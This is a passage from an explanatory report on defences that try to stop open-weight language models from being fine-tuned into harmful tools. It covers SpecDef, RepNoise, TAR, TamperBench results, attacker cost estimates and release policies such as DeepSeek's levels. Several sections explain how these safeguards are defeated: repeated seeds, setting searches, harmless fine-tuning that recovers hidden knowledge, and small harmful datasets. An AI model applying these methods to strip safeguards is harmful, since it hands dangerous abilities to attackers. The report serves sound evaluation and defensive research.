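steps. L measures how sharply the ground curves, D is the distance from the starting weights to the lowest point, and ε is how close to the lowest error the trainer wants to get. Making L 10,000 times larger therefore makes training take about 100 times as many steps.

The researchers focused on curvature after rejecting two other ways to slow an attacker. A developer could start the attacker in a valley with no way down to a lower one, but such valleys are rare in large networks and extremely hard to find. The developer could also increase the distance D, but a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks.

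SpecDef changes a few of the model's layers. A layer's weights stretch the incoming signal by different amounts in different directions. SpecDef greatly increases the largest of these stretches and compensates elsewhere in the network, so the model gives nearly the same answers but is much more sensitive to changes in its weights. If the stretches are large enough, any training step small enough to avoid breaking the model is too small to have an effect.

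The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B after unlearning, with the chosen stretches multiplied by 10,000. Every attempt to restore its knowledge of dangerous biology broke the model, whatever the step size. The same multiplier worked on the smaller gpt-oss model, though 1,000 did not always work. The researchers also retrained Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, to produce nudity. With SpecDef, none of the 205 test images contained any, compared with about 62 with an earlier defence called IMMA. They count a broken model as a successful defence, because the attacker can't use it.

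Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo SpecDef and restore the original training speed. The attacker has to work with a larger model, but the added size grows much more slowly than the defender's multiplier. If the defender squares the multiplier, the added size only doubles. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, so a better version of the same idea would have the same weakness. The researchers conclude that future defences will have to work differently.

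They distinguish safety, which aims to prevent accidents and careless misuse, from security against a determined attacker. SpecDef may be useful for safety, since a person who doesn't know how it works will probably fail to retrain the model.

### What the defences cost

These defences can make a model less capable or harder to adapt, by very different amounts:

| Defence | General ability | Harmless fine-tuning |
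|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 46% to 45% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | Worked as well as in the original on five writing tasks |
| TAR, biology version | 67.3% to 54.7% on MMLU without the related subjects | Raised the score in economics by 5 points |
| SpecDef | Changes of about one point or less on several tests | Slowed as much as harmful training |

TAR's 12.6-point reduction in MMLU score understates the model's loss of ability. MMLU's questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The original model scored 42.3 points above that, and TAR removed 30% of this margin. A developer can preserve more ability by choosing a weaker setting. With a λ_TR of 1 instead of 4, the model scored 62.5% on MMLU, but its dangerous biology score after attacks rose from 35.2% to 39.9%. A company competing for users would find either loss of ability hard to accept.

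SpecDef, by contrast, leaves the model's abilities almost untouched, but it makes fine-tuning as hard for honest users as for criminals. A developer who uses it therefore gives up one of the main reasons to publish the model's weights.

TAR also burdens honest users. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that a model fine-tuned for a harmless project may perform badly if the project's data contain some of the restricted material. A biology company might not be able to keep such material out of its data.

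The methods vary even more in how much computing they need. SpecDef takes less than 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of the smaller gpt-oss model. Simko and colleagues used about 2,000 hours of graphics-processor time on Triplet, including their experiments. TAR needed eight Nvidia A100 chips for a model with 8 billion parameters. For each subject, it simulated 48,000 attack steps (750 rounds of 64) to protect against attacks that mostly lasted 500 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues say the method must become more efficient before developers can use it on larger models. RepNoise avoids the simulations, but it needs matched pairs of safe and unsafe answers, which are expensive to collect.

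### Why a defence may fail against a new attack

A defence trained on examples of attacks may learn to stop those attacks but not others. RepNoise could handle attacks that differed slightly from its training examples. When Rosati and colleagues left whole categories of harm, such as violence and crime, out of the defence's training data and then attacked with them, the harmfulness score stayed at 0.14 or below. But those examples came from the same dataset as the ones used for the defence, and a real attacker is unlikely to use that dataset. Harmful questions from another dataset could break the defence, and so could stronger attacks with more data.

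Tamirisa and colleagues found a similar weakness while developing TAR. One type of attack defeated an early version and raised the biology score to 58.7%. After they added a short form of that attack to the simulations, the score after the full attack fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They take this as a sign that developers can repair such weaknesses, but developers have to find them before releasing the model. The final version of TAR was still weaker against some fine-tuning methods that differed from those in the simulations.

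Averages also hide the result that matters most, because an attacker can try many methods and keep the one that works. Suppose that a defence stops 95% of all possible attack settings. An attacker who tries 40 of them at random has a chance of

1 − 0.95^40 = 87%

of finding at least one that succeeds. Hossain and colleagues, who searched for the best settings, found at least one highly effective attack on every model they tested, including versions protected by TAR and Triplet.

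Casper and colleagues think training against a wider variety of attacks might produce protection that generalises better, since each existing method uses only a narrow class of attacks. They also suggest running the defensive training for much longer or doing it during pretraining. Another suggestion is to study models that never learned a dangerous subject, to see what a defence should imitate. But they acknowledge there may be fundamental limits to how deeply any training can remove knowledge a model already has.

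### Raising the cost of an attack

Even if a defence stopped every known method, an attacker with enough data and computing power could train a new model from scratch. The cost of getting the same ability in another way is therefore an upper limit on the cost of defeating any safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues accept this limit and consider only attackers with smaller budgets, as do the RepNoise and SpecDef papers. In practice the limit may be much lower, because an attacker can switch to a similar open model that has no such defence.

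This fits Casper and colleagues' modest aim of making harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Tamirisa and colleagues also admit that people can eventually get around TAR, and they recommend it only as a supplement to other protections. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences of this kind erode as training continues.

The number of training steps needed to undo a defence is a poor measure of how difficult the attack is. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that increased the number of steps tenfold would then add a few hundred dollars, which would discourage a curious amateur but not a criminal group. The attacker also needs suitable data, the skill to choose the right settings, and time for failed attempts. These could be more serious obstacles, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether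 obtaining the data would hinder attackers much.

The benefit of making safeguards harder to remove also depends on who is modifying the model. A business that fine-tunes a model on customer-service records isn't trying to remove its safeguards, so even a weak defence may keep them in place. An amateur who is trying to remove them may give up after a few attempts break the model, unless a skilled team has already published an unprotected copy to use instead.

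## Testing how long safeguards last

The researchers who invent a defence usually also choose the attacks that test it, and they can overlook one that works. A reviewer who doubts the defence can try other attacks on both the defended model and an undefended copy. If the two models end up equally harmful, the defence has failed.

Nobody can try every attack, so a claim of tamper resistance means little unless it names the attacks it covers. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests following the example of household safe ratings. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. Someone who has downloaded a model is less constrained than a burglar because nobody will interrupt the attack.

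### The choices that decide the result

The reviewer first has to decide which kinds of tampering to try. Most studies use only fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken a model's safeguards, such as removing parts of the network, storing the weights less precisely or merging two models. Researchers have rarely tried these deliberately against models trained to resist tampering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that simple, well-known attacks often get past newer defences such as TAR and SEAM, so a test limited to fine-tuning can miss a serious failure.

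Each kind of attack also has many settings, including how long the training lasts, how far each step moves the weights and how the examples are formatted. A defence may stop an attack with one combination of settings and fail completely when one of them changes slightly. The more combinations a reviewer tries, the closer the result comes to what a patient attacker could achieve.

The reviewer then has to score the attacked model's general ability as well as its harmfulness, because a badly damaged model may agree to every request and still be useless to a criminal. When Hossain and colleagues chose the attack that made Alibaba's Qwen3-8B look most harmful, without regard to its other abilities, the model's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%.

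Finally, the reviewer needs a measure of the attacker's effort. Researchers usually count training steps, but a step can involve any number of examples. A 500-step attack uses 32,000 examples at 64 per step, but 4,000 at eight per step. Papers may also count examples, tokens, computation, hours or money, and a defence that looks strong in one unit can look weak in another.

### Why published claims failed

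Qi and colleagues tested two defences whose developers had made their models public: RepNoise, which scrambles a model's internal response to harmful text, and TAR, which trains a model against simulated attackers. The researchers mostly used the kinds of attack that the developers had claimed their defences could withstand.

Qi and colleagues began by repeating the RepNoise tests with the same model, code, data and scoring. The original code always presented the attacker's examples in the same order, so they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results. But at two of the three training step sizes they tried, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

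TAR had the same weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the model's score on hazardous biology questions to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, not far below the undefended model's score. An attacker could therefore have broken TAR by repeating an attack that had failed in the published tests.

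Rosati and colleagues, who developed RepNoise, report this sensitivity in an appendix. Their result depended heavily on the random seed, a number that fixes the chance choices made during training. With one seed, the defence survived three passes through the attacker's data, but with another, the same attack defeated it in a single pass. They also found a stronger attack that raised the harmfulness score to 0.74, about as high as for the undefended model.

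Chance can also decide which of two defences seems better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a newer method called BECON. On the first random seed, RepNoise had a harm score of 16 and BECON 27, where lower is better. On two further seeds, RepNoise scored 44 and 37, while BECON scored about 25 both times. BECON averaged 26 over the three seeds and RepNoise 32, so testing only the first seed would have ranked them in the opposite order.

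Seemingly minor software details also affected the results. When Qi and colleagues replaced the original papers' fine-tuning code with a widely used standard version, the attacks became more reliable. Attacks on RepNoise then made the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. Small changes to the training schedule turned an attack on TAR that sometimes failed into one that consistently succeeded.

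The way testers ask questions can also hide what a model knows. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions, no better than guessing, when testers looked only at which answer letter it gave the highest probability. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its full answers, the score rose above 45% without any tampering. A later version didn't have this problem but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

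Both defences were supposed to remove dangerous knowledge or abilities, so Qi and colleagues tested whether they had done so. They fine-tuned the TAR model on text its developers had wanted it to retain, which should not have taught it anything about biological weapons. Its score on the hazardous biology questions largely recovered, which is strong evidence that TAR had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

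Averages made TAR look stronger than it was. Qi and colleagues count 28 attacks in the original evaluation, of which 20 were variations of one approach on the same dataset. Only two used a cheaper form of fine-tuning that largely broke the defence. Suppose that 26 attacks each leave a model scoring 30% and the other two raise it to 65%. The average is

(26 × 30 + 2 × 65) ÷ 28 = 32.5%.

This looks close to guessing, but an attacker who picks either of the last two methods gets a model that scores 65%.

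Qi and colleagues examined only two defences, whose developers had been unusually clear about what they were trying to prevent. The experiments can't show that every defence is equally fragile, but they do show that a defence can fail even when its developers reported their results accurately.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues published TamperBench in February 2026 to give researchers a common set of attacks and scores. It covers 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added defences, including TAR, Triplet and circuit breaking.

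The team tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Six fine-tuned the model on harmful material: two used ordinary fine-tuning, one used a language other than English, and three trained the model to comply with a particular style of jailbreak. Two more used harmless text. The last altered the model's internal activity without changing its weights.

The researchers tried 40 groups of settings for each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, using a search program that learned from earlier attempts. This made 6,720 attempts in total (21 models × 8 attacks × 40 groups of settings). They didn't vary the settings of the ninth attack because each run took seven to eight times as much computing.

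They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a test in which an AI grader scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and a compliant answer scores more if it is specific and convincing. To measure general ability, they used 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test with ten possible answers per question. The reported result for each attack is

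the maximum of H(c), subject to U(c) ≥ 0.9 × U₀.

H(c) is the model's harmfulness after an attack with settings c, U(c) is its general ability after that attack, and U₀ is its general ability before it. For example, if a model starts at 45% on MMLU-Pro, an attack counts only if the model still scores at least 40.5% afterward.

The most effective attack on each model scored above 0.74. On 14 of the 21 models, that attack was one of the three based on jailbreaks, which averaged 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.81 or 0.82, so an attacker would lose little by using this simpler method. Attacks that interfered with a model's internal activity were comparatively weak against the larger models.

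TAR held up best among the five defended models. Its worst result was 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama model's, and after malicious tampering it still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But even before any tampering, TAR's MMLU-Pro score was only 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the loss came from ignoring the required answer format, but the score was still only 24% when an AI grader allowed for this. Some of TAR's apparent safety may therefore come from making the model less capable.

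Triplet kept its general ability but gave almost no protection against malicious tampering, with a worst result of 0.87 compared with 0.88. Samuel Simko led the work on Triplet and also helped develop TamperBench, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain its poor result.

The researchers themselves then applied seven defences to each of three models. With four of the defences, results on the two chat models stayed within 0.04 of the undefended result. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks remained at 0.70 or higher. TAR lowered this average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

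These results are less certain than those for the five published models because the team had to rebuild each defence and used its standard settings. Training the Llama model on the same kind of data without CTRL's selection method damaged its abilities just as badly, so the choice of data may have caused the model's loss of ability under CTRL.

How well a defence appears to work depends on the test:

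| What changes | One version of the test | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | GPT-4o-mini: Triplet 0.85, undefended model 0.85 | Smaller grader: Triplet 0.70, undefended model 0.76 |
| Purpose of the fine-tuning | Malicious: Triplet 0.85, undefended model 0.85 | Harmless: Triplet 0.26, undefended model 0.35 |
| Strength of the attack | At most 64 steps and 2% harmful data: Qwen3-8B with a tuned defence called Booster, 0.07 | Full strength: the same model, at least 0.82 |

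The last row may explain why many papers are optimistic. Some developers designed their defences to resist weak attacks, and a paper that tested Booster only against the weak attack could accurately report that the defence nearly eliminated harmful answers.

TAR also looked much stronger with the smaller grader, averaging 0.41 for harmfulness compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. TAR and Triplet therefore have a clearer advantage with the smaller grader than with the other, although both graders scored the same attacks.

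Low scores for small models can also be misleading. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter version 0.84. They refused about equally often, but the smallest model scored lower because its answers were less specific and convincing. Further training by the developer didn't have a consistent effect either. Qwen3's finished chat models were slightly harder to make harmful than its base models, while Llama's chat models ended up more harmful than its base models.

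The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes the 21 models tested as among the most popular open-weight language models and reports that the team could defeat all their built-in safeguards. This description is overstated, since five were research versions with added defences and others were base models rather than finished assistants. They were also far smaller than the leading open models of 2026, but a short follow-up found similar weaknesses in two larger models. After fine-tuning on only 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93.

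TamperBench mainly tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests, so its results don't establish how long filtering dangerous material out of the training data can protect a model. Other researchers could use its tools to find out.

### Losing safeguards by accident

People can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Qi and colleagues cite an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2024), which found that ordinary fine-tuning could make a model more willing to answer harmful requests.

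Defences against deliberate tampering don't necessarily stop harmless fine-tuning from weakening a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its willingness to answer harmful questions. But this result overstates the risk to a typical company, because they used examples designed or selected to have this effect. One set gave the model a new persona, and the other came from research into which harmless data break safety training.

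TamperBench fine-tuned models on 1,350 extracts from books, which few people would expect to make a model dangerous. The models still became more harmful, with little loss of ability. But TamperBench again reported the most harmful of 40 attempts, so its scores show how harmful a model could become by accident, not how often this happens.

Scores after harmless fine-tuning were 0.26 with Triplet and 0.35 without it, which suggests that a defence can reduce accidental damage even if it barely hinders an attacker. Qi and colleagues consider this useful progress, as long as developers don't present it as protection against deliberate misuse. A company can also repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning, which costs little and doesn't depend on the original developer's defence.

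### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Casper and colleagues found that defences fail much sooner in outside tests than their developers report. Developers often claim that a model withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In outside tests, the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps, and ordinary safety training and unlearning have failed within dozens of steps.

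Part of this gap comes from comparing examples with steps. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples make about 313 steps, so a claim of "ten thousand" and a finding of "several hundred" could describe the same attack. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which hides the difference in units.

Different units can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Qi and colleagues broke RepNoise and TAR with attacks no longer than those in the original papers. They quote a claim that TAR resists attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but their successful attacks lasted 1,000. In the abstract of the published TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues say only that the safeguards withstand hundreds of steps, which is close to what outsiders found.

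Safeguards based on filtering the training data have lasted longer, up to 10,000 steps in tests by the models' own developers. An outside team that searched as widely as Hossain and colleagues did might find that these safeguards fail in fewer steps.

### What the steps cost an attacker

The following calculation checks Casper and colleagues' estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars:

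cost = hours per run × number of chips × price per chip-hour × number of runs.

The table's estimates are based on the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which ran for 10,000 steps and took 17 hours on two chips. They assume that each chip costs $3 an hour to rent and that time rises in proportion to the number of steps. The last column allows for 40 attempts of that length because TamperBench tried 40 settings for each attack.

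| Steps withstood | Time for one run | Cost of one run | Cost of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7 minutes | $0.65 | $26 |
| 500 | 51 minutes | $5 | $204 |
| 5,000 | 8.5 hours | $51 | $2,040 |
| 10,000 | 17 hours | $102 | $4,080 |

This agrees with Casper and colleagues' estimate of tens of dollars for a single run. The run would take hours on two chips, but an attacker could rent more to finish sooner. Making a defence last 5,000 steps instead of 500 adds $46 to the cost of a successful run, or about $1,800 if the attacker has to try 40 groups of settings. Repeated failures therefore matter more than the length of any one run, and a defence that makes attacks unpredictable may still waste an attacker's time.

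The best open models are far larger, so the cost would be higher. If it rose in proportion to the number of parameters, 40 runs of 5,000 steps on a model 100 times as large would cost about $204,000. That would deter most individuals but not a well-funded group, which could also find good settings on a smaller model first.

Skilled work adds to the cost of an attack. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that if an attacker already has a model that can help with the engineering, tamper resistance mainly raises that cost. As coding models improve, the need for skill will probably deter fewer attackers.

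Dangerous data may be harder to get, but whether an attacker needs any depends on what the safeguard did. If it only trained the model to refuse, a small public dataset can be enough to undo it. An attacker could easily get the 64 examples that made Llama 3 70B so harmful. An attacker also doesn't need dangerous data if unlearning has only hidden the knowledge, since Qi and colleagues largely recovered it from TAR without using dangerous text.

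If the model never learned the subject, data can cost an attacker far more than training steps. A $30,000 dataset, which is within the range O'Brien and colleagues suggest for biology, would cost almost 600 times as much as one 5,000-step run in the table, so making the defence withstand more steps would barely change the attacker's total cost. However, the attacker could reuse the dataset on every new model.

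A reviewer can fine-tune the defended model on harmless text to get some idea of whether dangerous knowledge is missing or only suppressed. If the dangerous ability returns, the knowledge was still in the model, and attackers can recover it without dangerous data. If it doesn't return, the knowledge may be missing, or the reviewer may not have found the right settings.

### Reading a durability claim

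These questions help to judge a claim that a safeguard resists tampering:

- **Who tested it?** A result is more convincing if outsiders who understood the defence designed attacks specifically to break it.
- **What did they try?** "Resists fine-tuning" is a narrower claim than "resists tampering".
- **How hard did they search?** Look for many settings, several random seeds and the worst result as well as the average.
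- **What did they measure?** The tests should cover both harm and general ability, with more than one question format and grader.
- **What did the defence cost?** Compare the model's ordinary abilities before and after the defence, without any attack.
- **Does harmless fine-tuning undo it?** If so, companies may remove the safeguard by accident, and attackers may not need dangerous data.
- **How much would a successful attack cost?** Convert the steps into examples, hours and money, then add the cost of failed attempts, data and skilled work.

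## Deciding whether and how to release the weights

Testing gives a developer an estimate of how dangerous a model could become and how long its safeguards would last. The developer then has to decide whether to publish the weights, and if so, how quickly and to whom. Concordia AI and Z.ai set out rules for this decision in their November 2026 framework, and DeepSeek did the same for its own models in a policy published that December.

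### Why the danger level is lower for open weights

Tse and colleagues, who wrote the November framework, use two kinds of line. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards. They take both from a general framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It covers areas such as offensive hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Many of its procedures assume that the developer can restrict access, monitor use and withdraw a model. To adapt the lines to open weights, Tse and colleagues consider four dimensions:

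- **Deployment environment** is where and how people run the model, including the field, the users, the local rules and any oversight. A company can set some of these conditions for a hosted service. Someone who downloads the weights can use them in a hospital, a bank or an unsupervised private project.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause harm. This includes malicious users, human error and unexpected behaviour that appears after other people modify the model. Publishing the weights gives them to everyone at once, from ordinary users to well-resourced attackers.
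- **Enabling capability** means the abilities that make a particular harm possible, especially those without which it could not happen. For an open model, the developer has to measure them with a worst-case evaluation.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. It improves when companies that make DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, for example, or when organisations strengthen their computer security.

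The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when

danger from (environment, threat source, capability) > what resilience can absorb.

Nobody can calculate this, because the framework has no scale for either side. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension.

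Tse and colleagues set thresholds lower for open models because published weights lack the protection around a hosted service. A company that filters requests and bans abusers can offer a model that would be too dangerous without those controls. They acknowledge that the contrast is less clear in practice, because people have misused closed products too, and customers who fine-tune a hosted model can sometimes override its safeguards. They also think open communities may get better at spotting threats, which could allow thresholds to rise over time.

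Tse and colleagues lower the threshold for a model's ability as released. If a developer instead tests the model after adversarial fine-tuning, the score already includes the effect of removing refusals. The lack of monitoring and account bans would still justify a lower threshold for that score, but lowering it further because people can strip refusals would count the same weakness twice.

Resilience is the hardest dimension to apply. Publishing weights can increase it because defenders can run and adapt the model themselves, but only if they do so faster than attackers benefit. Tse and colleagues conclude that the same model could be too dangerous for one society and acceptable for another, or for the same society later. But a developer can't publish weights only for well-prepared societies. Attackers can use the same downloaded model against a bank that has spent heavily on defence and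 a hospital in a country with weak computer security.

The framework covers how open weights affect misuse and accidents, but not loss of control. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes loss of control more likely than a closed release does, and they plan to add it to the framework if such evidence appears.

### What each zone permits

The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

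| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, including the risk from modified copies | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow reports of the model's effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms add safeguards | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers and auditors, limit access to particular uses, or offer a hosted service while still evaluating the weights |
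| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

The rules for open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. The rules for closed models rely on identity checks, filters and monitoring, while the developer of an open model has to reduce the risk before publishing it.

A staged release usually ends with public weights. If the model is as dangerous at the last stage as at the first, the stages have only delayed the harm. They need to allow time for tests to settle a doubt about the model, for the developer to remove a dangerous ability, or for defenders to fix the weaknesses that attackers would use. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating such efforts until the risk is acceptable. They also treat a change in the form of release as a reason to repeat the affected tests, so a developer shouldn't rely on results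 from a hosted service when it publishes the weights.

They want developers to report how uncertain their estimates are, because tests often make safeguards look more durable than they are. A developer whose best estimate is only just inside the green zone should probably treat the model as yellow.

A developer may also discover after publishing a model that it belongs in the red zone, perhaps because someone has found a new way to draw out a dangerous ability. The developer then has to rely on platforms, defenders and other organisations to limit the harm.

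### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on its website that says it will continue to release model weights, but under set conditions. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) links to the policy and describes its main rules. DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It assigns a separate level in each area, so a model with a modest overall ranking can still face strict conditions because of one dangerous skill.

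The most detailed press account of the 12-page document comes from 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The levels work as follows:

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the risk against DeepSeek's red lines, apply strict safeguards, test the model without guardrails, consider a staged release and get the approval of an internal committee |
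| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show in an internal record that the remaining risk is below the red line by a safety margin; otherwise, keep the weights closed |

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that L3 weights need the committee's approval too. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that keep working after release, which in practice favours filtering the training data over adding filters to a service.

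DeepSeek judges the release of a model's weights separately from its release on the hosted service. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), permission to offer a model through the website doesn't include permission to publish its weights. The company could therefore sell access to a model for months without letting anyone download it.

DeepSeek's evaluations cover what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for a given form of release reduce the risk enough. For example, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is useful for a hosted service but less reassuring for open weights, because someone can fine-tune the model to change its inclinations.

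Press accounts differ on which models have to pass the test without guardrails. 程 lists it as a condition for L2. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek requires it for every model whose weights it plans to publish, and TechNode reports the same. TechNode and 刘 describe switching off the hosted service's protections for the test, but neither mentions fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals. If DeepSeek only switches off the service's filters, the test will miss abilities that refusal training hides. OpenAI's test of the released gpt-oss missed such abilities when the model refused every long-answer biology question.

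For each risk, DeepSeek records its severity, likelihood, uncertainty and the sources of that uncertainty, along with what the release adds, both by itself and to a cumulative total. DeepSeek won't go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that the company could pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

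L1 is the weakest part of the policy because it depends entirely on a comparison with other open models. In hacking, the strongest open models of late 2026 include Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI judged able to attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own. A new DeepSeek model just below that level would be L1, and the company could publish it without checking it against any red line. A model could also drop from L2 to L1 as soon as a competitor published a stronger one. DeepSeek's record of cumulative risk might reveal the problem, but an L1 model doesn't need the committee's approval.

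The policy is still stricter than DeepSeek's apparent earlier practice. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for apparently doing no safety testing before it released V3.2 in December 2025.

### Options between a hosted service and full release

A developer can learn about a model by giving some people access to it before everyone has the weights. What it can learn, and what it can still undo, depends on the form of access:

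| Form of access | What the developer can learn | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers on its own servers | What specialists can make the model do | Almost everything, by ending access |
| Monitored public service | How many different people use the model, and how they get past its refusals | It can block accounts, change the model or withdraw it |
| Fine-tuning on its own servers | What people train the model to do, and whether its safeguards survive | It can stop serving the modified versions |
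| Downloads for approved users | How the model behaves on other people's machines, if they report it | It can turn away new users but can't take back copies |
| Public weights | What outsiders publish or report | Nothing already downloaded |

A developer can also set a date for publishing the weights and offer any of the earlier forms of access before then.

Hosted fine-tuning is especially informative because it lets people modify the model while the developer watches. Companies that sell fine-tuning usually try to block dangerous training data, which encourages abusers to disguise it. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer preparing an open release would normally want to allow such data, to see how people might misuse the published weights. Abusers would then have little reason to hide it. However, people who know the weights are coming can wait and misuse the model in private.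 Developers therefore probably learn more from early stages about careless or impatient users than about determined attackers.

Approving each download keeps the weights away from most people, but only while every approved user protects them. If one user shares the weights or has them stolen, the developer has in effect published them unintentionally. Letting vetted users run the model on the developer's servers avoids this risk, though some research on a model's internal workings requires the weights themselves.

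According to Thinking Machines, defenders in every staged release have to work with a capable model to prepare for it, but widening access also lets in more people who could misuse it. The company's answer is to choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step. It also warns that stages have to move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date. A long delay may protect the public from a new model while closed models, and then other open ones, overtake it.

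Developers can also publish a weaker version of a model. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news article, Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking ability. How much this helps depends on how the companies reduced that ability. If training only hid it from ordinary users, fine-tuning the weights may restore it.

Few developers of popular open models have described a staged release. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 16 models or model families, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, and found no mention of one. Some developers may have staged their releases without reporting it.

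### The staged release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai announced a two-week delay before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking skills. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and opened an API through which other software could use the model. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

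Developers could learn something different from each step. Security specialists can judge whether a model finds real flaws or only solves exercises, and how much guidance it needs. If it finds a flaw in their products, they can fix the flaw before attackers have the weights. But a few partners can test only some software, and a fix protects only the people who install it.

Wider access brings in users with other languages, skills and intentions. Z.ai could use this stage to see which requests got past the model's refusals and whether anyone was trying to use it for attacks. It would learn less about what people might do with a modified copy, because they would still be using the company's version on its servers.

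Publishing the weights let outsiders test the model without Z.ai's permission or supervision. Epoch AI reported the model's working attacks on Firefox in October, after the weights were public. A result like this is far more useful before publication, when the developer can still warn software makers or withhold the weights.

Tse and colleagues don't report what the vetted partners found or what findings would have led Z.ai to cancel the release, so it is hard to tell whether the company was still deciding during the two weeks or had already decided and only delayed the release. Three of the framework's contributors work at Z.ai, so the framework's use of GLM-5.3 as a good example is not independent.

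The release shows that a company can delay releasing the weights of a leading open model and still publish them later. The delay also gave defenders at least some time with the model before everyone else had it.

### The assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines based its decision to release Inkling's weights mainly on marginal risk. It explained its assessment of Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on 31 July 2026, shortly after publishing their weights. Neither was among the most capable models available, so the company mainly compared them with existing open models.

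Thinking Machines decided that comparing Inkling's dangerous abilities with those of other models was necessary but not enough. Inkling can process images and sound as well as text, and the company designed it for people to customise. Either feature could make an existing harmful ability easier to use. For example, a model with no more information about a dangerous procedure than its rivals might still help a novice more if it could process a photograph and explain what had gone wrong.

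The internal tests had three parts. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and examined what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of misuse, including direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the models used software tools. The third used text, images and audio in 17 languages, and paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar. These pairs can reveal whether a model is too permissive and answers both prompts, or reacts to superficial features and refuses both.

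Both models performed much like other open-weight models in all three parts. This supports the claim that they added little risk, but it doesn't show that they were safe.

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release:

| Tester | Subject | What the test could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse | Ways to make the model break the company's rules for its behaviour |
| Handshake AI | Suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety | Answers that could harm vulnerable users, who may have no intention of misusing the model |
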